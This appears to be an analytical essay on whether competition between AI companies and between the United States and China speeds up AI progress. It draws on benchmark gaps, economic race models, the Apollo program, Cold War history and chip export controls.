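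Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A small percentage can represent many months of work. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a difference of 5%. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so that difference equals more than six months of progress. The percentage also depends on the index's arbitrary zero point.

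The gap between the best American and Chinese models is wider in the most recent figures. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that no Chinese model was among the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Some of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

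All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models in private. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training the underlying model. The gap between what the companies can build may therefore be several months larger than the gap between their products.

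### A $500,000 match

Magic, a small American company, is an extreme example of the access effect. In September 2026, its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reported that one of the company's pretrained models matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretrained model with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The training run cost roughly $500,000.

Magic measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text. Unlike loss per token, this doesn't depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. The company trained models at several sizes, fitted a curve to their losses, and used it to estimate how much compute its method would need to match each competitor. To match V4 Pro, it would need 48× less compute on private program code, 45× less on recent research papers and 127× less on worked solutions to mathematics problems. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the corresponding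 figures were 47×, 35× and 15×.

The savings came from dozens of changes to the model's design, training method and text. Magic tested each change by training three models of different sizes and kept it only if the trend suggested it would help at large scale.

The $500,000 doesn't include the cost of finding those improvements. Training the three previous versions of Magic's model took about 41 times as much compute as the run that matched V4 Pro. That compute would cost about $16 million at the price of Magic's newest chips, excluding salaries and smaller experiments. The company also focuses on software and AI research and gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so its savings would probably be smaller for a general-purpose model. Even so, a small company without a huge stock of chips has pretrained a model as good as the leading open-weight ones at predicting code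 and research papers.

Pretraining is only part of the work. After a short period of reinforcement learning, Magic's $500,000 model solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek's finished V4 Pro solved 65%, but DeepSeek had presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning. A larger Magic model, which cost about $4 million to pretrain, solved 72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved them all.

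Magic couldn't compare its efficiency with that of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies don't release their pretrained models. Magic cites evidence that Meta's Muse Spark is about 3.3 times as efficient as Moonshot's Kimi K2. On program code, where Magic is 31 times as efficient as K2, that would make it about nine times as efficient as Muse Spark. The leading companies may be more efficient than Meta.

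Even if the leaders weren't ahead on methods, their compute would give them an advantage. The Abilene data center described earlier could support a pretraining run about 2,500 times as large as Magic's biggest recent one. If OpenAI's methods were no better than DeepSeek's, a run of that size would still have around 50 times as much effective compute as Magic's. If OpenAI learned Magic's methods, it could use them in the larger run.

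### Does a close follower make the leader faster?

A follower a few months behind could push the leader to hurry, because customers will soon have an alternative. It could also make leading less profitable, because the leader has less time to earn back the cost of each advance. Release dates, prices and spending offer some evidence on both possibilities.

Leading developers now release models much more often. Cloutier and colleagues find that the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in 2022–2024 to 120 days in the first period of reasoning models, and then to 51 days. Open-weight models also caught up faster, taking 8.5 months to match o1 but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

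More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because each one can be a smaller step. Epoch AI's index rose at a steady rate from late 2024 to June 2026, while the interval between releases fell by more than half. At 14 points a year, releases 120 days apart add 4.6 points each, and releases 51 days apart add about 2.

Competition can also bring a release forward without changing the research behind it. In early 2026, nearly every leading Chinese developer rushed out its best model before the Lunar New Year because of rumours that DeepSeek was about to release V4, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. DeepSeek released nothing until April. American companies could also save time by shortening their tests. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, about twice the estimated delay for Anthropic's Fable 5. If leading companies cut the remaining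 delay to a few days, the public would get better models about four months earlier, but progress would then continue at its old rate unless earlier access to users' data also helped the companies improve their next models.

Followers' models cost less to use than the leaders' models. In UK AISI's tests, tasks that both models could reliably solve cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The difference is smaller across a wider range of models. Tunguz (2026) calculates that a typical leading open-weight model is about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

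By December, some American models were both better and cheaper than Chinese ones. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. Cheap competitors may have encouraged OpenAI to make its models more efficient, but OpenAI has plenty of reason to do that anyway, because it has more demand than its chips can meet.

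Low prices have not yet cut the profits of leading enough to discourage companies from trying. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by August, even though GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in between. Interconnects notes that demand for American models stayed very strong. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $16 billion a quarter, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. The difference has to cover other costs, but it helps explain how a company with a lead of only a few months can keep increasing its research budget.

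Followers may still affect investment. Without them, Anthropic might have charged more and spent more on research, or it might have felt less need to spend. A shorter lead would make training costs harder to recover. To repay a $500 million training run during its lead, a company has to earn about $63 million a month from the model, above running costs, if the lead lasts eight months, and $250 million a month if it lasts two.

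Leaders can also protect their lead by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers. Epoch AI notes that this would make distillation harder. These limits would slow followers and delay public access, though the leaders' own research could continue at the same pace.

Frontier developers are the companies best placed to take customers from one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all the top ten models on the December index, and all three have far more compute than the companies following them. If competition has shortened the time between releases, much of the pressure probably came from these three, none of which needed cheap training to enter the market.

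## Do races speed up research in theory and in history?

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would progress without the other two. But economists have debated since at least the 1940s whether competition encourages innovation. Since the 1970s, many of their models have described a race in which several firms pursue the same discovery and the first to succeed takes the reward.

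### Buying a chance of discovery

In one of the simplest models, from Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm spends money on research, which gives it a constant chance per year of making the discovery. A firm with a rate of 10% a year waits 10 years on average (1 divided by 0.10). The rates of independent rivals add up, so two such firms have a combined rate of 20%, and the first success comes after 5 years on average. A third firm brings it forward by 20 months, and a tenth by only about six weeks.

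Adding the rates is correct only if the rivals' chances of success are independent. Suppose half of each firm's 10% comes from an idea that both are developing in the same way, so they would succeed on the same day. The combined rate is then 15%, and the average wait is 6.7 years instead of 5. If the two research programs are identical, the second firm saves no time. If they rest on the same mistake, both firms get stuck.

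Rivals tend to try different things. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this research, gives the example of Intel, which tried to develop two competing kinds of microprocessor at once, found this too difficult and dropped one. Separate companies can more easily keep developing both.

Rivals may also compete for the same inputs. Suppose a second firm can get researchers and chips only by taking half of the first firm's. If a firm's rate of discovery is proportional to its resources, each firm now has a rate of 5% a year, and the average wait is 10 years again. If smaller teams get more out of each researcher, so that half the resources give 71% of the rate, the wait falls to 7.1 years. But if research is more productive at a larger scale, so that half the resources give only 35% of the rate, the wait rises to 14 years. This last case is a real possibility in AI, because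 the benefits of some methods appear only in very large experiments.

### Does each rival try harder?

In Loury's model, a firm pays for all its research at the start. Each extra rival makes it less likely to win, so it spends less. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption and gets the opposite result, that each extra rival makes a firm spend more. Its firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost until one of them wins. An extra rival shortens the race, so a firm that raises its yearly spending expects to pay the higher bill for less time, and it also has more to lose by being slow.

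The next table applies both models to the same example, in which the rate of discovery rises with the square root of spending, firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and the prize is just big enough for a firm without rivals to choose a 10% rate of discovery.

| Firms | Loury: each firm's rate | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: each firm's rate | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
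| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 10% | 10 years |
| 2 | 9.4% | 5.3 years | 11.8% | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 7.8% | 3.2 years | 13.2% | 1.9 years |

In Loury's model, where research is an upfront cost, each of four competing firms spends 39% less than a lone firm would. In Lee and Wilde's model, where research is a running cost, each spends 75% more. The first discovery comes earlier with four firms in both models. AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data center is largely an upfront cost, while salaries and short-term chip rental are running costs that a company can stop paying.

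Both models also assume that the winner keeps the whole prize. Gilbert finds that competition usually encourages innovation when inventors have exclusive rights and usually discourages it when others can use the same technology. In one model without exclusive rights, adding firms raises the industry's total research spending but reduces the improvement each firm achieves, because they all pay to discover the same thing. Higher spending under rivalry is therefore weak evidence of faster progress.

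### Close rivals and distant ones

How close the rivals are also matters. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compare what a firm earns now with what it would earn after innovating. Suppose a firm that pulls ahead of its only rival earns $100 million a year and the rival earns nothing. If the two firms are level, each earns $40 million when competition is gentle and $10 million when it is fierce.

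| Firm's position | Gain from innovating, gentle competition | Gain from innovating, fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | $60 million | $90 million |
| Behind its rival | $40 million | $10 million |

Fierce competition makes firms that are level with their rivals innovate more, because they earn little by staying level. But it makes followers innovate less, because catching up brings them into a price war. When competition is weak, firms in most of the model's industries are level, so more competition raises innovation. When competition is already strong, most industries have a leader and a follower, so more competition lowers innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

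Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at margins of around 5%. Because successful innovation can reduce competition, they also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape.

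Later studies have given mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, report a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. They conclude that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so their verdict is not entirely independent.

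For AI, the theory suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should respond more to one another than to companies several months behind. But it also assumes that a firm one step ahead does no research, because if it took another step, its rival would automatically copy the previous one. This assumption fits AI badly, since leading AI companies keep spending heavily even though others copy them.

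Other models in Gilbert's survey allow longer leads. If steady spending guarantees success, a follower that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can proceed as if it had no rivals. If success also depends on luck, the follower has a reason to continue. In some versions, the follower outspends the leader, which can rely on what it already knows.

### Speed from taking fewer precautions

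A team can also get ahead by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

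Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and there it has added a risk of disaster of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

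s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, full precautions set a team back by as much as the difference between the best and worst possible capability.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
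|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk because losing hurts more. More teams usually raise it too, since each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by gambling. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

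The danger also increases when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak will take risks it would otherwise have avoided. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the second team, which is nearly all of it if the two are close. Risks fall when capability counts for more, which the model represents with a higher μ. With μ at 2 and two teams at full enmity, the probability of disaster is 0% when teams know no one's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows everyone's.

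Racing doesn't improve research in this model, because each team's capability is fixed before the race begins. The model also doesn't include time, so it predicts who will win and how safely, but not when. Suppose a project takes eight years of research and two of testing. A team that skips the tests finishes two years early. If it skips them on every later project too, it completes one every eight years instead of every ten, but skipping tests can't make it any faster than that. Better research methods have no such limit, and a team can build on them in its next project.

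### Races between states

Later models replace the teams with governments. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter, m, sets how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 99% when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Knowing a rival's progress can now make a race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. The risk is higher when capabilities are public than when each state knows just its own, but only in very decisive races.

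In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine the state that is behind in a race. If that state is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, it doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. If it is capable and very hostile, it cuts corners while still behind. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done.

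*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose to race or pause. Racing is the only stable outcome if the states are nearly level and fear a rival's victory more than losing control of the technology. Like the other models of races between states, it is mainly about whether states accept danger. To find out whether rivalry makes states invest more in research, we have to look at what governments have spent.

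### Apollo

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in April 1961. Six weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing before the end of the decade.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 1964 | $4.2 billion | 3.5% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
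| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

NASA's budget grew eightfold in five years, mainly because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets.

NASA's budget peaked three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969. By then NASA had paid for most of the rocket's development and the launch facilities, and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War. Once the United States had won the race, it had little reason to raise the budget again. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972. After inflation, NASA's spending in 1975 was about a third of the peak.

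The space race almost certainly brought the Moon landing forward, though nobody can know by how many years. It didn't permanently raise the pace of space exploration. Apollo was also well suited to a large budget, because its engineers understood the basic physics and NASA could hire companies to work on many of the project's thousands of hard problems at once.

Haste may also have delayed the Apollo program. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and investigators found serious faults in the spacecraft's design and quality control. NASA didn't fly a crew for the next 21 months.

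### The missile gap

A race can start even if the rival isn't ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States kept working on the first atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

The "missile gap" followed the same pattern. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, a new estimate based partly on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been four.

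By then, Kennedy had already raised the planned defence budget by $6 billion between January and July 1961, to $47.5 billion. More than half of the increase was for the Berlin crisis, but earlier requests had sped up missile production. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

The false belief can't explain the whole buildup. Kennedy's defence secretary had already told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the buildup continued for years after the new estimate. Campaign promises and pressure from the Air Force, which wanted even more missiles, helped keep it going. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by 1972 there was a real gap. That year's arms agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054.

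Much of the money bought more copies of weapons that engineers had already designed. A government that fears a rival's AI could likewise spend heavily on data centers to run existing models, which would do little to improve future models.

### When the models apply to AI

These models predict faster AI research only if being first is worth a lot. A patent gives the winner years of protection, but AI followers have recently matched the leaders within about four to eight months. The leaders still earn large revenues in that time, so being first is valuable, but much less so than in Loury's model. Governments may value being first more highly. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a state that believes this has a reason to race even if its lead would be brief.

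Racers also need to know when the race is over. Everyone could tell when Apollo had succeeded, whereas AI developers have no agreed point at which they would stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model an endless contest in which a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If the risk of disaster is low enough, both firms race forever. An AI race might therefore avoid the collapse in spending that followed Apollo. However, the model fixes the maximum speed of development, so racing can keep firms from slowing down but can't raise that maximum.

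Finally, extra money has to buy extra research. NASA could order more rockets and hire more engineers within a year or two. AI developers also have money, but a large new data center takes about two years to build, and experienced researchers are scarce. If rivalry doubled a developer's computing budget but pushed chip rents up by 30%, about as much as they rose in early 2026, the developer would get 54% more computing. If every developer doubled its budget before any new chips arrived, rents would double and none would get more computing.

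## Has rivalry between the United States and China sped up AI?

The United States raised NASA's budget eightfold in five years out of fear of the Soviet Union. If rivalry with China were having the same effect on AI, it would be easiest to see in government spending. Governments can also speed up AI by approving power plants and data centers faster, regulating less, or buying AI for their armed forces. Keeping research secret and denying chips to the other side also affect the pace, but mostly by slowing someone down.

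### Public and private money

The clearest figures for American public spending on AI are military. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined $2 billion or so a day in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the military figure is older and may leave out secret programs, and the companies' figure includes more than AI. But even if the Pentagon now asked for ten times its 2024 request, that would be less than 3% of what the four companies plan to spend.

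The Chinese state is more closely involved, but the sums are still small compared with American companies' spending. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's testimony to Congress, describes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target. The fund equals about two months of the four American companies' capital spending. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Meta spent nearly twice that yearly amount in the third quarter of 2026.

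National figures miss much of China's support for industry. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 80% of the contest for government support takes place at the local level. Even so, R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, guesses that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon generate more spare cash than the Chinese state can direct to AI (Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*; Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026).

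Rivalry could therefore greatly increase total spending only by making private companies spend more. On the same podcast, Chan instead attributes their spending to a race among American developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. The developers also have commercial reasons to spend, since their revenue is growing fast and they compete for the same customers. These reasons would exist even if China had no AI industry.

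Nobody has measured how much of the spending would disappear without the rivalry with China, but we can calculate how much difference a given share would make. The next table uses the earlier example in which effective compute grows 15× a year. It assumes that without the rivalry, developers would have spent less on training but had the same methods and chip prices.

| Share of training spending due to rivalry | Effective compute, compared with no rivalry | Time gained |
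|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 2 weeks |
| 25% | 1.3× | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2× | 3 months |

These gains happen once. If the share of companies' spending due to rivalry had risen from zero to half over five years, developers would have gained three months, making progress about 5% faster. The true gain could be larger, because companies also spend on experiments that lead to better methods, or smaller, because extra demand raises the price of chips. Half is probably too high, given how many other reasons the companies have to spend.

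### Permits, rules and military contracts

President Trump called his 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Transformer reports that the plan calls for removing regulations, approving AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for defense. If Washington had carried out the whole plan quickly, these measures might have sped up AI more than federal money.

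Power is the most important of them, because a shortage can delay a data center that a company has already paid for. In April 2026 Chan still described energy as a gap in American policy and asked for simpler permits, faster connections to the grid and more transformers. In June Edelman said that companies had announced far more data centers than they were on course to finish, mainly because of permits and partly because of financing. Local opposition has also grown. The race argument has given federal officials a reason to hurry, but it hasn't removed the delays. Removing them would bring capacity online earlier but wouldn't necessarily make it grow faster afterwards.

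China builds power plants much faster than the United States. Chan reports that it added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. But AI rivalry can't explain most of that, because China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, according to *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). China's AI developers are also short of chips, so the extra power does little for them for now.

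The effect of rivalry on regulation is harder to trace. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. R1 may have helped defend the decision but is unlikely to have caused it. In California, opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release, warned that the bill would help China take the lead. Rules like these affect when the public gets a model more than how fast research on the next one goes.

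Military demand for AI looks small beside commercial demand. Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, both argued for a bigger military AI budget to counter China. Palantir later won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI signed a $249 million deal in 2022. By comparison, Anthropic now takes in more than $10 billion every two months.

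Secrecy probably slows research, because developers repeat work that others have already done. American companies share fewer results than they used to, but Chan links this to the rising scale and cost of compute, and a company would hide expensive results from its American competitors too. Rivalry with China has added some secrecy. American developers now exchange information about attempts to distill their models, and Chan notes that Anthropic is restricting access to Claude. This kind of secrecy should slow followers more than leaders.

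Some American policies make little sense if speed is the priority. Ostrovsky reports that the government has introduced a $100,000 fee on visas for skilled foreigners, although American developers depend heavily on researchers from abroad.

### Keeping chips from China

Export controls exist because of the rivalry, but their effect is hard to judge, partly because they have changed so often. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, finds a long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, with several reversals.

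| Date | Decision | Chinese access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and 2023 | US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | US announces that it won't enforce that rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | US agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case | Looser |
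| November 2026 | US restricts chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Tighter |

The H200 is an H100 with more memory and about the same computing speed. After a 2025 summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The January rule limited China to half as many chips as were sold in the United States and gave the American government up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that each chip also had to pass independent tests in the United States and that buyers had to screen their own customers.

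Many in Congress objected. A week later, despite White House opposition, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licenses for such exports (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, later accused Trump of turning the controls into a bargaining chip, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

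In November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the license applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives combined totals for Nvidia and its competitor AMD, shown in the first two rows below. The other figures are for H200s only and come from *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

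| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| US government approved | over 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland | about 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 |

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, that would be about 90,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

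The number of chips approved is large for China but small compared with the world's total. If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would have a little under 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known data center, and less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. A company with 10,000 H200s has about a tenth as many chips as developers used to pretrain a leading model in 2024.

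Estimates differ on how much the H200s would have added to China's own supply. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in January that the new rule could let in 890,000 of them, more than double what Chinese manufacturers would produce in 2026. That implies Chinese output of under 450,000 chips, but Chan cites plans for 750,000 from Huawei and 500,000 from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. Companies often miss such targets, and the chips aren't equally powerful. There is also some doubt about where the chips come from. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP cited evidence in a letter that manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea had made Huawei's flagship chip (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

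### Less compute, better methods, more Chinese chips

The controls have almost certainly slowed Chinese developers so far. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Chan agrees that the controls have made large training runs harder, although a lack of capital also matters for start-ups.

A shortage of chips gives developers a stronger reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek designed a form of "sparse attention", in which the model uses only some of the earlier text, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot AI trained a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which take much less memory. Chan thinks Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency largely because they have to.

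Even so, the export controls may not have produced a net gain in efficiency for the world. American developers also want cheaper models and are moving to 4-bit numbers. Magic, the small American company that outdid DeepSeek on training efficiency, faced no export controls. A shortage of compute seems to be enough to push developers toward efficiency, whatever its cause. A developer that loses half its chips must also double its efficiency just to make up the loss, and it has fewer chips for the experiments that might show it how.

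Efficiency gains could still advance frontier research, because American companies can use published Chinese methods in larger training runs. This may be the main way export controls speed up that research. The controls may also leave slightly more chips for American buyers, but approved sales to China are too small a share of world supply for that to matter much.

The controls have had a clearer effect on China's chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% of it by 2025, according to figures Chan cites. This shift exaggerates their progress, since the controls had taken Nvidia's best products off the market. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They have to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which ruins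 more chips and raises costs. They still aim to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 silicon wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years.

In 2014, China set out to lead the world in chips, so it would have built up the industry even without export controls. Chan thinks the controls made it a much higher priority. Edelman wonders whether Xi could have won enough support at home for such an expensive program without them, and says we may never know. If the program succeeds, the world will have a second large source of advanced chips, and the controls might speed up AI in the 2030s after slowing it in the 2020s.

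Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, which American officials are trying to limit. The November rule requires a license for chips that will go into a data center serving these companies above a set level, equal to about 760 H100s by that chip's published speed. It also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits.

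### Beijing's own restrictions

China could have had many more H200 AI chips than it accepted. Its customs officers blocked them in January. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the government was letting in limited numbers by August but required companies to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Beijing now limits Chinese companies' access to American chips at home, while Washington limits their use of those chips abroad.

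Beijing has chosen to protect the market for domestic chips rather than take the American ones, which would have helped China build the best possible model next year. This is also a response to rivalry, but it slows Chinese AI in the short run. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, suggested in January that the restrictions might be partly for show, because appearing to block imports pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips and gives Washington the impression that China doesn't need American ones. But the 600,000 chips still in Hong Kong in November suggest that the limits were real.

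In October China also proposed export controls on 40 technologies, which would ban exports of 14 and restrict 26 (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of these technologies concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the thresholds. The restrictions would cover a large model's core technology if the model uses at least 10^26 operations of compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites or connect their own software to them. The restrictions would apply to selling or licensing the technology abroad, handing control of a company to foreigners, or installing an unpublished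 model overseas.

Technology that is already public is exempt, and that includes most of China's best-known models. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are exempt even though both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit, but it isn't exempt, because its developer has kept it closed.

荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. China's commerce ministry describes the new list as routine and says it isn't aimed at any country.

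The draft would slow the spread of unpublished Chinese methods, but American developers would lose little as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. American developers would lose more if Beijing later narrowed the exemption.

### Whether there is a race at all

American officials often treat the race as a fact. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Mast warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. Amodei has argued that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The concern has some basis, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Even Chan, who rejects the idea of a single AI race, wants the United States to stay ahead in cyberattack skills, because a Chinese developer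 that developed them first could test its model on American defenses.

A country can stay ahead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up, and people who believe in the race draw opposite conclusions about policy. Mast wants to keep chips from China. Sacks argues that America wins if the world, including China, runs on American technology, and Nvidia makes a similar case for selling more chips. A government that believes in the race could therefore choose among several policies, only some of which would speed up AI progress.

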